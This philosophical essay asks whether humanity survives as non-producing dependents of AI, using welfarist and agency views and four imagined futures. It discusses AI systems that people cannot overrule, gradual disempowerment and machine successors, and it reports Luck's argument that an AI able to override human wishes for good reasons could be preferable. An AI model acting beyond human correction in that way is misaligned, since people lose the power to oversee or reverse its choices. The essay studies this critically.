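# Whether humanity survives if people live on as dependents who produce nothing

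## The question and four cases to test it on

Non-producing dependents are people whose labour the economy no longer needs and who live on what others, human or machine, provide. If machines came to do all the work, the whole species might live this way. Billions of people would be alive, fed, housed and safe, but nobody would have any use for their work. Whether humanity would then have survived depends on what "survival" means. The answer matters to anyone writing a survival guarantee, which is a lasting commitment, in law or in the design of AI systems, that humanity will not go extinct or be replaced. Humanity is replaced if other beings, such as AI systems, take its place, which could happen while many humans are still alive. Billions of idle people would satisfy a guarantee that required only living humans, so its drafters need to know whether they want that.

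An economist has worked out how an economy could get there. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two premises: that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the knowledge of how to turn raw computing power into every kind of useful work, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food or energy, has to expand if the economy is to go on growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, does not. In his model machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, if not always alone, and from then on a worker is worth at most the computing power it would take to replace her. Add up those amounts for everybody and call the total $H$; call the machines' computing power $Q$. In the long run wages cannot exceed the fraction

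$$\frac{H}{Q+H}$$

of all income, and since $Q$ grows while $H$ stays put, the fraction shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, and cites an estimate that machines might one day reach $10^{54}$ in total. Wages would then be less than a trillionth of a trillionth of income. The $10^{54}$ is speculative, but the argument only requires that $Q$ keep growing. The claim is about the long run, though. He puts the world's present machines at $10^{21}$, and by the same count several billion brains still add up to thousands of times more.

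People in this economy can still have jobs. Wages stay above zero, and if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up no lower than before AGI and probably higher. But the economy no longer needs anyone to work. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". His workers fit only half of the definition of non-producing dependents, since the economy doesn't need them but they may well support themselves. The four imagined futures described later go beyond his model and assume that nobody works for pay, because even a small wage would make it hard to tell exactly what people had lost.

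### Four things that can be lost separately

That mismatch suggests that the phrase "non-producing dependents" conflates four things. Producing is making or doing something that other people want. Providing for oneself is living on an income, earned or owned, that nobody has to grant as a favour. Collective control is people's combined power to decide how their society runs and to reverse what they reject. The fourth is taking part in a shared endeavour that began before its current participants and that they expect others to carry on.

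A child of eight has almost none of these. She produces nothing, lives on what her parents give her and cannot vote. But she is learning to read and perhaps to play the violin, and nobody would say she is outside the shared endeavour, since her elders are passing it on to her. A pensioner has stopped producing too. She provides for herself if she lives on savings, but if the state pays her out of this year's taxes, she depends on people who still work, though she can vote on how much they pay. A landowner who lives on rents is fed by his tenants' labour, so in one sense he is as dependent as the child. But the courts will enforce his title to the land, and he doesn't need anyone's goodwill to eat. In the centuries when only property owners could vote, he had far more control than the people who fed him.

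The reverse also happens. A foreign worker may produce, support herself and sing in a choir with a long history, but have no vote where she lives. Someone who looks after three children at home produces a lot but may have no income. Some well-paid people with full voting rights take no interest in anything that will outlast them.

Some evidence suggests that these distinctions matter to the people concerned. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of empirical findings with AI in mind, concludes that people who leave work by choice may fare much better than people forced out, even in the same material circumstances, and that financial dependence can itself wear away a person's agency. The people in such studies left work in societies where most others kept working, so the findings are a weak guide to a world in which nobody works. Still, they make it hard to treat having no job as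 a single condition with a single effect.

### Well-being, agency, control and final value

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Individual agency is a person's capacity to form aims, choose and act on them. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treats these as two perspectives on a person and holds that neither can be reduced to the other. A doctor who gives up a comfortable practice to work in a war zone may be much worse off while doing exactly what she set out to do. If a machine predicted and met a person's every want, that person might be very comfortable but have hardly any aims of their own.

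A standard of collective control that required people to supervise everything would be too high, because no modern society would meet it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. It uses two separate measures, a score between 0 and 1 for how much influence people have at a given time and the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A country under a weak emergency government might score low on influence but still be very likely to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent loss as an endpoint distinct from extinction and from the collapse of civilisation, and one that people could reach while numerous and prosperous.

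It is also easy to set the bar for collective control too low. For example, the bar might require only that an AI system consult everyone before each decision, leaving it free to ignore what they say. Drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people who remain unconvinced must be able to stop the decision and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever made it. The ability to organise is not enough either. Garza-Vázquez (2022) defines collective agency as a population's opportunity to identify, organise and act together for common goals, and a town that puts on a festival every summer has some collective agency in this sense, no matter who rules the country.

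Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Two people can both want elections but disagree about whether they have final value. One wants them because rulers who can lose office tend to treat people better, and would give them up for a kinder system that worked. The other thinks self-government is part of what people should have, even if it makes them no happier. The idea also applies to humanity as a whole. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going: that we should maximise the number of happy lives, and that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to its final value.

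### Three senses of "humanity"

Frick's second reason is a reason to sustain humanity, but what that means depends on which of at least three senses of "humanity" we use. In the plainest sense, humanity is all living humans, and it ends when the last one dies. In this sense, humanity survives in a world of contented dependents.

"Humanity" can also mean the capacities typical of the species, such as language, reasoning, making and enjoying art, and responding to moral reasons. These capacities could disappear while human bodies remained, and they might also appear in something that isn't human.

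"Humanity" can also mean an enterprise that continues through time. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in a passage reproduced by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, writes that we understand a human life as having a place in "an ongoing human history". According to an essay in the New Statesman (2020), philosophy, literature, sport and religion give people's lives meaning partly because of their place in a story that runs across generations. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, reports a thought experiment of Frick's that separates this sense from the other two, in which each generation starts from scratch with no knowledge that any earlier one existed. The people are human and their minds work well, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. Finneron-Burns herself prefers a definition that joins human bodies to reason, culture and flourishing.

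Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, says that which sense to use depends on why one cares about human survival. He imagines a far future with no human organisms and billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of human brains and with much the same psychology. To decide whether to call these minds human, someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will ask how closely they resemble us. Someone who cares about which values govern the future may accept utterly strange descendants, as long as they became strange for good reasons.

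### Surviving and having a good future

Whether humanity survives is a different question from whether the future is good. Mogensen separates the two by picking a date and comparing possible worlds that share our past but differ in whether humans die out by that date. This treats survival up to the date as an assumption and leaves how well things can be expected to go as a separate question. Humanity could survive into a terrible future if a world government kept everyone alive but wretched. The future might also be good without humanity, at least in the plainest sense of that word, if conscious machines prospered for a million years after the last human died.

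The two questions are connected, since Mogensen also holds that what we value shapes what we count as human. This hardly matters for dates close to our own time. As he points out, the nearer the date, the more likely it is that the end of humanity and the end of the species *Homo sapiens* coincide on any reasonable definition. But a permanent guarantee also covers the distant future, so its drafters have to consider cases where the two might not coincide.

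### The four cases

**Governing owners.** Nobody works. Everyone owns a share in the machines and has a vote on how to use them. The machines do what the vote decides, and a later vote can undo an earlier one. The shared ownership is close to one of Restrepo's suggestions for an AGI economy, which is to treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns, but the vote is added here. These people are in the landowner's position, but without tenants, and they choose how to spend their time.

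**Kept but active people.** AI systems that people cannot overrule provide everything, and provide it well. Families raise children, orchestras rehearse, congregations meet, and people go on investigating the world and arguing about how to live. Sparrow takes his subtitle from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky the computers "might decide to keep us as pets", and this case is a version of that future in which people stay active. They live under what Pettit calls domination, meaning that a power they do not control could interfere in their choices, even if it never does. This could come about through a coup or through the step-by-step loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. The case assumes that people could do science in earnest beside machines able to finish the job in an afternoon, though it is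 fair to doubt this.

**Kept and idle people.** The same AI systems provide the same things, and people are very content. They have friends, meals, games and love affairs, but no undertaking outlasts a generation. Nobody continues a predecessor's research or passes on a craft. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, describes science as a cross-generational endeavour in which people with limited individual abilities have slowly worked out how nature operates. In this future that endeavour has stopped, though nobody banned it. Unlike Frick's forgetful generations, these people may know that it once existed.

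**Machine successors.** No humans remain. AI systems have taken over science, art and moral inquiry from people and carry them on. These systems are not scanned human minds of the kind Mogensen imagines, and they may or may not be conscious.

| | Living humans | Economy needs human labour | Humans own what supports them | Collective control by humans | Shared endeavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
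| Governing owners | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Up to the owners |
| Kept but active people | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kept and idle people | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Machine successors | No | No | No | No | Yes, among machines |

The active people do produce in the wide sense, since they raise children and play music that others want to hear, but the machines would go on providing without any of it. The economy doesn't need human labour in any of the four cases, so anyone who judges them differently must have some other reason. If the governing owners choose to keep up the arts and sciences, they differ from the kept but active people mainly in ownership and control. The active and idle cases are harder to compare, because idle people lack the shared endeavour, and a life with no long undertaking probably also calls for less individual agency. Anyone who finds the idle world worse should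 ask which of those losses is the reason.

### Three views

On the welfarist view, humanity's survival matters only for how well people's lives go. Work, votes and traditions count to the extent that they make those lives better or worse.

On the agency view, humanity survives in the sense that matters only while people direct their own lives and their shared affairs. People do not meet that condition if they are well looked after by a power they cannot overrule.

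On the project view, humanity survives, in the sense that matters, only while an endeavour shared across generations continues. If people let it lapse, their contentment does not replace what has ended.

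## The welfarist view: what matters is that people's lives go well

Welfarists judge a future only by how well off everyone in it is. In *Welfarism*, Bramble says that which of two possible worlds (complete histories of the universe) is better depends entirely on how individuals fare in them. Heathwood (2010) distinguishes welfarism from a theory of well-being, which says what is good for a person. Welfarism adds that people's getting what is good for them is the only thing that makes a situation good.

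Bramble distinguishes pure welfarism, on which only people's levels of well-being count, from impure welfarism, which also counts related facts such as how evenly well-being is spread or whether people deserve it. An impure welfarist could hold that it is better for people to enjoy what they have earned, and so rate a world of dependents lower because nobody in it has earned anything. A pure welfarist would value an hour of a dependent's happiness as much as an equally happy hour of a farmer's. The pure version is the one that fits the claim that only people's well-being matters.

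Neither version settles who has survived. A welfarist could think very well of a future without humans, since its value includes, as Mogensen stresses, every being whose interests matter morally. So she needs a separate test of survival, and the usual one is that some humans are alive. Humanity then survives in all of the four cases except that of the machine successors, and what remains to ask about the other three is how good they are. (Critics charge that a welfarist would let happier machines replace us, but that is a complaint about the ranking of futures.)

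### A loss that nobody suffers

Welfarism appeals partly because nothing would seem to matter in a universe without sentient beings. Bramble adds that most of the obviously good things, such as health, peace and prosperity, seem good chiefly because they make lives better. He also cites the philosopher Simon Keller's challenge to rival views, which is that anyone who believes in a value besides welfare should hesitate when it requires her to make people worse off for something that benefits nobody in that case.

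Imagine engineers who could redesign a world of idle dependents so that everyone had to vote on important questions and spend years training in sciences that machines had mastered long ago. Suppose that, all things considered, this would leave everyone a little worse off. The engineers would have to tell a woman that her life and her children's lives will go worse so that humanity can count as having survived. It is hard to see why she should agree. But this argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody would be better off. Many critics of the idle world think that voting and science are part of a good life, so they would reject that assumption. They disagree with the engineers about well-being, and could be welfarists themselves.

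Most of us already give the welfare of dependents equal weight. When a baby or a pensioner is in pain, we think the pain is bad regardless of whether that person produces anything.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, gives a different argument, aimed at philosophers such as Frick who think that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He compares extinction with an endless future in which every life is barely worth living, and then with one in which every life is just short of worth living. Between the two he imagines a long series of futures, each differing from the next in a single life. Someone who counts only welfare can add up the welfare in each future and judge it better than extinction if the total is positive and worse if it is negative. Someone who believes in a further value has to say how many bad lives it can outweigh. Fanciullo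 argues that any answer will either let the value of humanity outweigh too much misery or make that value stop counting at an arbitrary point.

This worry about keeping humanity going even if people are miserable is reasonable, but the idle people's lives are far too good for it to apply. Someone could agree with Fanciullo completely on this point and still think a world of idle people is worse than an equally happy world of active ones.

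### Kept and idle people on three theories of well-being

How good the idle world is depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three standard answers: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of goods. Each leads to a different judgment about the lives of people who are content but have no long-term projects and no control over their keepers.

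For a hedonist, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is, and by that measure idle people would probably do better than almost anyone who has ever lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this version with a soul who must choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the faint pleasures of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's version, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Likewise, a long enough period of mild, idle contentment would outweigh a short, brilliant history of discovery.

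John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. This ranks the human's life above the oyster's, but it is a weaker objection to the idle world than it may seem, because idle people can read Shakespeare all day. They do miss the pleasure of writing or discovering something that others will build on. An old objection to Mill's view is that he stops being a hedonist if quality adds value beyond how pleasant an experience is.

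On a desire theory, a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Idle people want company, food and play, and they get them. If one of them wants to vote the machines out of office and can't, she is worse off for it, but a neighbour who never thinks about it is not. On more careful versions of the theory, what counts is what a person would want over her whole life if she knew the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk from a very early age. He can now become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays. His life might well have gone better outside. Similarly, an idle woman who has never spent ten years on anything may not know what that is like, and her life might have gone better if she had done it.

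She may also have considered the alternatives and turned them down. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. On the informed version of the theory, counting grass is the best life for her, however odd it looks. Playing cards is likewise best for people who have read about science and self-government and still prefer cards. The theory is also awkward for anyone who wants to help, because a person benefits only from getting what she actually wants. If an idle woman would want a laboratory once she understood research, giving her one today doesn't benefit her until she comes to want it.

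An objective list theory names things that are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The idle people have plenty of positive emotion and good relationships, and games can be engaging. Their accomplishments are small, perhaps a chess title, and they may not find much meaning. Other lists include knowledge, which idle people can acquire from the machines but do not add to, and autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. They choose how to spend each day but cannot change the arrangements they live under. Whether their lives go well overall depends on how much each item counts. Perfectionists, who think that things are good for us because they develop human nature, would probably judge the idle world most harshly.

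Objective lists can seem elitist, because they imply that a contented person may be missing something she doesn't want. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which goods such as achievement benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Forcing research on a contented card player would then do him no good, but a child who grew up loving research might gain a great deal from it. A hybrid theorist could therefore leave the adults alone and still object to how the idle world raises its children.

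### Autonomy at a price

A welfarist who counts autonomy and achievement among the things that make a life go well can criticise the idle world in nearly the same words as someone who holds the agency view. The two still disagree about what could make up for losing autonomy. For the welfarist, autonomy is normally one good among several, and enough friendship and joy can outweigh its loss. If the governing owners quarrelled bitterly for centuries, this welfarist might well prefer the idle world. On the agency view, contentment cannot compensate, because humanity survives in the sense that matters only if it directs itself.

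They also disagree about collective control. Suppose the governing owners lost their vote and became kept but active people. One vote among billions gives nobody much say, so each person's daily life might be almost as autonomous as before. A list theorist would count a small loss for each person, and could fairly ask whether better services had made up for it. On the agency view, the loss of collective control matters most. A welfarist could move closer to that view by saying that a group can have a well-being of its own. Philosophers have discussed this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but most discussion concerns individuals. Even a welfarist who thinks the loss is enormous will say that humanity has survived and is worse off.

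### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the 1989 version, in which you can plug in for life and have any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. You will not remember plugging in. Nobody needs you outside, because "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide machines for everyone. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as a sign that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

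Apart from coming from another galaxy, these beings are a lot like the AI systems in the two kept worlds. But the idle people are not plugged in, and their friends are real and love them. A closer match to being plugged in would be a version of the kept but active world in which the machines secretly stage discoveries for human scientists to make. The scientists would feel what Marie Curie felt but would have discovered nothing new. If the feelings are the same, a hedonist has to say that their lives go as well as hers.

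When Dan Weijers put Nozick's original case to 79 people, 84 per cent chose reality over the machine. But about a third of those who refused the machine seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that it would break down. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to dislike of risk and to status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are). In earlier experiments, he told people to imagine that they were already in a machine. When the real life on offer was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed in the machine, and when it was a millionaire's life in Monaco, half did.

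Weijers also asked 82 people about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best times there. Of these, 54.5 per cent thought he should choose to spend the rest of his life there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so a person could value reality and still choose the machine for him. When Rowland repeated the survey with happiness equal in both lives, 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

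The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. The sample was small, though, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people in such comparisons favour the real life because it does more good for others, not because it is better for the person living it.

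A hedonist can also accept that the intuition is strong and explain why it would be useful even if it were false. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, while people who think an activity is worth doing for itself become absorbed in it and enjoy it more. So believing that real achievement matters might make us happier. This may explain why we hold the belief, but it gives no reason to think the belief is mistaken. The surveys suggest that most people put some weight on reality and rather more on pleasure. If most people are right, hedonism is false, but the idle people still have good lives, because they live in the real world and enjoy it.

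### Wanting only what is on offer

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He has an adaptive preference, which is a preference that someone forms or changes to fit what they can get. If the idle people have come to want only what their keepers provide, getting everything they want may not show that they are doing well. This is mainly a problem for desire theories. A hedonist can answer that if the fox is truly happy without the grapes, he is no worse off. A list theorist can say that the grapes are good for the fox even if he doesn't want them.

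Desire theorists usually respond by raising the standard a desire has to meet, for example by counting only the desires of an informed person. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises the worry that stricter conditions encourage policies that override what people actually want. The danger would be greater in the kept worlds, where AI systems that nobody can overrule might decide that the inhabitants would prefer something else. It may also be impossible to work out what the inhabitants would want if they were informed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to critics who doubt that informed preferences exist or that anyone can reconstruct them. An idle person's choices reveal little about her informed preferences, because she has never had to choose between comfort and power.

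*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) offers a less strict test. It argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the irrational ones. If a runner injures her knee, comes to love swimming, and is glad of the change when she looks back, her new preference needs no correcting. By this test, idle people who reflect on their tastes and endorse them have lives that go well. But the test is only as reliable as their reflection. Everyone would pass if the keepers had shaped both people's wants and what they think of those wants.

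The charge of sour grapes also fits some of the idle people's preferences better than others. They are free to take up science, so their lack of interest in it may be an ordinary preference, like not caring for opera. But they cannot have control over the machines, and if they all say they never wanted it, there is more reason to suspect sour grapes.

### How many dependents should there be?

So far the number of people has not mattered. But according to *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020), the most common argument for making the avoidance of extinction a global priority is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives, which would make it, in Henry Sidgwick's words, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". This is the argument from additional lives, which Knutzen calls Opportunity Cost. It holds that it is good for humanity to continue as long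 as happy lives sufficiently outnumber unhappy ones. On this view dependents count in full, so a future with a trillion contented dependents is far better than one with a billion equally contented ones.

If more happy lives are always better, the number should rise until each newcomer costs the others as much well-being as she gains. Today a newcomer usually works at some point and so adds to what there is to share. A non-producing dependent only divides it. To see where this leads, suppose the machines produce a fixed amount $R$ and share it equally among $n$ people. Let $r_0$ be the share at which a life is only just worth living, and suppose that every doubling of a person's share adds the same amount to her well-being. Total well-being is then

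$$W(n) = n \ln\frac{R}{n\,r_0}$$

and it is highest when each person's share is $e$ times $r_0$, or about 2.7 times the bare minimum for a life worth living. If the machines could support $10^{16}$ people at that minimum, ten billion people would have a million times the minimum each and a well-being of 13.8 on this scale. The best population would be about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, each with a well-being of 1. Everyone would be much worse off, but the total would be some 27,000 times higher. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, but the pull towards a vast population of people with modest lives is familiar. Derek Parfit called its extreme form the repugnant conclusion: for any population with very good lives, there is a better one, vastly larger, in which every life is barely worth living.

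Maximising average well-being instead favours having fewer dependents, since each gets a larger share of a fixed amount, at least until there are so few that they become lonely. Bramble points out that on this view a world with only one person could be better than a world with any number of very happy people, if she were slightly happier than they were.

The rival view is that only the well-being of people who exist anyway gives us reasons. Making an existing person happier is worth doing for her sake, but nobody misses out if a happy person is never born. Many who hold this view add that we should not create people whose lives would be miserable. On this view, no particular number of dependents is the right one. The people alive now may choose to have fewer children and larger shares, or no children at all, even if the number then falls to zero. Bramble describes a generation that unanimously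 decides to be the last. Its members get what they want, and no later people exist to complain. The decision still strikes him and many others as very bad, but it is hard to say for whom it is bad.

It is also hard to treat creating happy people as neutral. Frick discusses John Broome's "greediness objection", which is that this neutrality can cancel out real losses. Suppose that adding a billion dependents is neither good nor bad in itself but leaves everyone else with less. The whole change can then count as neutral too, so that we can no longer call it worse, even though everyone who would exist anyway has lost something.

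A related view, which Bramble calls narrow welfarism, makes distant futures difficult to compare. It holds that one world can be better than another only if some of the same individuals exist in both. But a large change in how people live also changes when they conceive their children, and therefore which children they have. After a few centuries, a future in which people own and govern would contain entirely different individuals from one in which they are idle. A narrow welfarist could not call either future better, even if the idle people were miserable. Wide welfarists avoid this problem by comparing how well off people are in each future, whoever they are, but they must then choose whether to compare populations of different sizes by total welfare, average welfare or some other measure. A guarantee meant to last for centuries will mostly protect people whose identities depend on what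 we do now, so a welfarist who drafts one needs the wide version.

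## The agency view: people must direct their own affairs

Getting her way is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to do well. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, gives several examples: you can be well but unable to lead the life you wanted, lead that life and be unhappy, or be happy with very little freedom. A welfarist can accept these examples and still count only well-being, whereas the agency view also gives independent weight to self-direction.

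### Why well-being does not secure agency

Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, explains that Sen measures agency by a person's success in pursuing all the goals she has chosen on reflection. These goals can be anything, such as eating well, owning a sports car, protecting the environment or ruining an enemy. A doctor who went to work in a war zone succeeded as an agent but lowered her own well-being. Keleher also describes a woman with a nice house, plenty of food and good clothes who may not be free to choose what she wears or invite anyone to dinner. She has a fair amount of well-being but hardly any agency, and she could lose even the house if her husband died.

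Getting what you want is not enough for agency either. If a candidate's armed supporters force a woman to vote for him when she was going to anyway, she casts the vote she wanted but doesn't act as an agent. Sen does count it as a kind of agency success when a person's goal comes about without her involvement, for example when a war she wanted to end stops for unrelated reasons. Keleher thinks this is a mistake because the outcome didn't result from any power of hers. That seems right, since otherwise people would become more successful agents whenever the machines happened to produce outcomes they liked.

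But agency doesn't require doing everything yourself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that Sen had an "athletic" image of people, in which life is valuable only if they actively choose most of what is in it. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen with Sen's own example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would not want it. She does nothing, yet what happens depends on her preference. Keleher similarly argues that nobody would gain any agency worth having by choosing the van and the airport for each letter she posts. So people would not lose their agency merely because machines grew the food and ran the trains, as long as the machines did it the way people wanted, and did it that way because people wanted it.

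Pettit sets two conditions for a preference to count as decisive. It must decide the outcome no matter what the person prefers, since otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Its effect must also not depend on anyone's favour, since otherwise a servant who gets her way only while her master likes her could free herself by learning to flatter him. Sen never spells out this second condition, though Pettit thinks Sen's reasoning supports it. It matters a great deal in the kept worlds, where AI systems would bring an idle woman a harp or a telescope, whichever she asked for. Her preferences on everyday matters meet the first condition but fail the second, since she gets what she prefers only because the AI systems are willing to provide it.

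### Each person's life, or everyone's together

"People must direct their own affairs" could mean only that each person must have agency over their own life, or it could mean that people must collectively control the affairs they share.

The kept but active people meet the individual demand but not the collective one. A cellist among them might choose her own pieces, argue with the conductor and spend years writing a history of bowing. She would have as much individual agency as most musicians today, and perhaps more, since she would never have to take a job to pay the rent. But if she and everyone else decided that the machines should stop mining a certain valley, the mining would stop only if the machines agreed.

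This assumes that a person can have individual agency while depending on someone else's favour. If that is impossible, the cellist fails the individual test too, because her nine years of work also depended on the AI systems' goodwill, and the two versions would give nearly the same verdicts in any world with an overlord. But most people would say that she was acting on her own aims. It seems better to say that she has agency but that her dependence makes her less free.

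There could also be collective control with little individual agency. If a commune voted every morning on what each member would do, wear and read that day, its members would control everything as a group but have almost no individual control over their own lives. The idle people fail the collective test, but it is hard to say whether they fail the individual one. They choose their card games and their lovers, and those are aims of a sort. Anyone who claims that humanity has ended among them by the individual test has to say how ambitious an aim must be to count, and it isn't obvious where to draw that line.

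### Sparrow's argument against kind keepers

Minsky's remark about pets was bleaker in full. He thought that once the computers got control we might never get it back, and that we would then survive at their sufferance. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, likes the idea, and has said that we want to be the family pet. Sparrow thinks it would be disastrous for human freedom even if the AI were friendly. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

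1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want to avoid being dominated.
3. If we should want to avoid that, we should hope that no superintelligent AI ever exists, even a friendly one.
4. So we should hope that no superintelligent AI ever exists, even a friendly one.

Premise 3 relies on Pettit's definition of domination, which has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to go by what the other person takes her own interests to be. A tax office constantly interferes with people, but they can appeal its decisions and vote to change the law, so in a working democracy it need not dominate them. If the cellist's orchestra wanted to build a concert hall on a hillside, the AI systems could stop it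 without having to answer to anyone, and the orchestra could otherwise choose the site itself. All three conditions would hold even if the AI systems had never stopped an orchestra from doing anything.

An AI's benevolence makes no difference because the conditions concern what it could do, whatever its intentions. Luck illustrates this with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment. Consulting people would not be enough either. Sparrow requires that they be able to overrule the AI, and most writers on superintelligence assume that people could not overrule a machine far cleverer than they are.

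Perhaps engineers could build an AI that was incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. Sparrow doubts that they could, and doubts that a machine with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. He adds that it might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what our interests are. Luck has a good answer to the worry about agency, though the other two remain. He points out that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

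Sparrow finally appeals to what Pettit calls the eyeball test. In a free republic, citizens can look each other in the eye without grovelling, because none of them is at another's mercy. People under a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. But the test measures how people feel, so it shows whether they are dominated only if they judge their situation accurately. After five centuries of unbroken kindness, people might be completely relaxed around the machines and pass the test, even though the machines had as much power over them as before. In such a world, Pettit's three conditions are a better guide to whether people are dominated.

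### Would God be unwelcome too?

Luck replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with God, and the argument then implies that we should not want God to exist. He uses a minimal philosophical definition from Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good but might never intervene in the world. Such a God could still interfere in our choices, and we would have no control over whether he did. Nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. So anyone who hopes that God exists, believer or not, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

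Some people will accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and suspected that many people had trouble with the idea of a cosmic authority. Others will look for a difference between God and an AI. God, if he exists, never took control from people who had it, whereas an AI would. Believers also run their own courts and parliaments, while the AI systems in the kept worlds run everything. These are real differences, but Sparrow can't easily use them, because his argument is about what a power could do, and God could do more than any machine.

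Luck himself rejects premise 1. He imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. In one future, its AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI can act against those interests when that is right, and it stops them. This AI dominates people, yet the second future is better. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something could still interfere for the right reasons. He draws a parallel with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing all their power to interfere arbitrarily would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

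The story about aliens does show that an unaccountable power might sometimes be useful. A court that answers to the people can stop some of them from committing a massacre, but it might not stop a massacre that all of them want. Still, a power could save the aliens by preventing atrocities and otherwise leaving people alone, without managing the food supply or deciding where orchestras can build. The comparison with children is even weaker. Children grow up, and until then someone outside the family can step in if the parents are cruel, whereas the kept people never come of age and no one can overrule their keepers. Luck acknowledges that children's vulnerability sets them apart from adults, and he does not argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves.

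Sparrow has to give up the claim that we should never want anything to dominate us, unless he is willing to say that God's existence would be unwelcome. This does little harm to his position, since he already allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He can still say that they would lose something very important. Luck gives up the premise that we should want unlimited freedom. He grants that the kept people are less free but denies that this has to be bad. Whether it is bad depends on whether the AI is the right kind of agent to have such power, and he isn't especially confident that it would be. The kept people would also have no remedy if they discovered that it was the wrong kind. In practice, that is a strong reason to side with Sparrow, whatever one thinks about God.

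### Danaher on people as patients

The philosopher John Danaher worries more about what people might stop doing than about who has power over them. His *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019) distinguishes moral agents, who can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do, from moral patients, to whom things are done and whose interests count. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn is only a patient. Danaher argues that as machines take over more of what people do, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and will mostly receive benefits. This could happen without superintelligence or malice, and he thinks it threatens a whole civilisation because liberal democracy depends on citizens who act and take responsibility.

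There is a little evidence about the "less able" part. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people about using generative AI at work. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and their effort shifted towards checking and assembling what it produced. But these are self-reports, and people may just think less about tasks that the AI does well. Critical thinking at work is also very different from moral responsibility. Someone who lets an AI draft her reports can still sit with a sick neighbour, and if she had no job she would have more time to do it. Danaher's worry becomes serious if people hand over care and friendship to AI as well.

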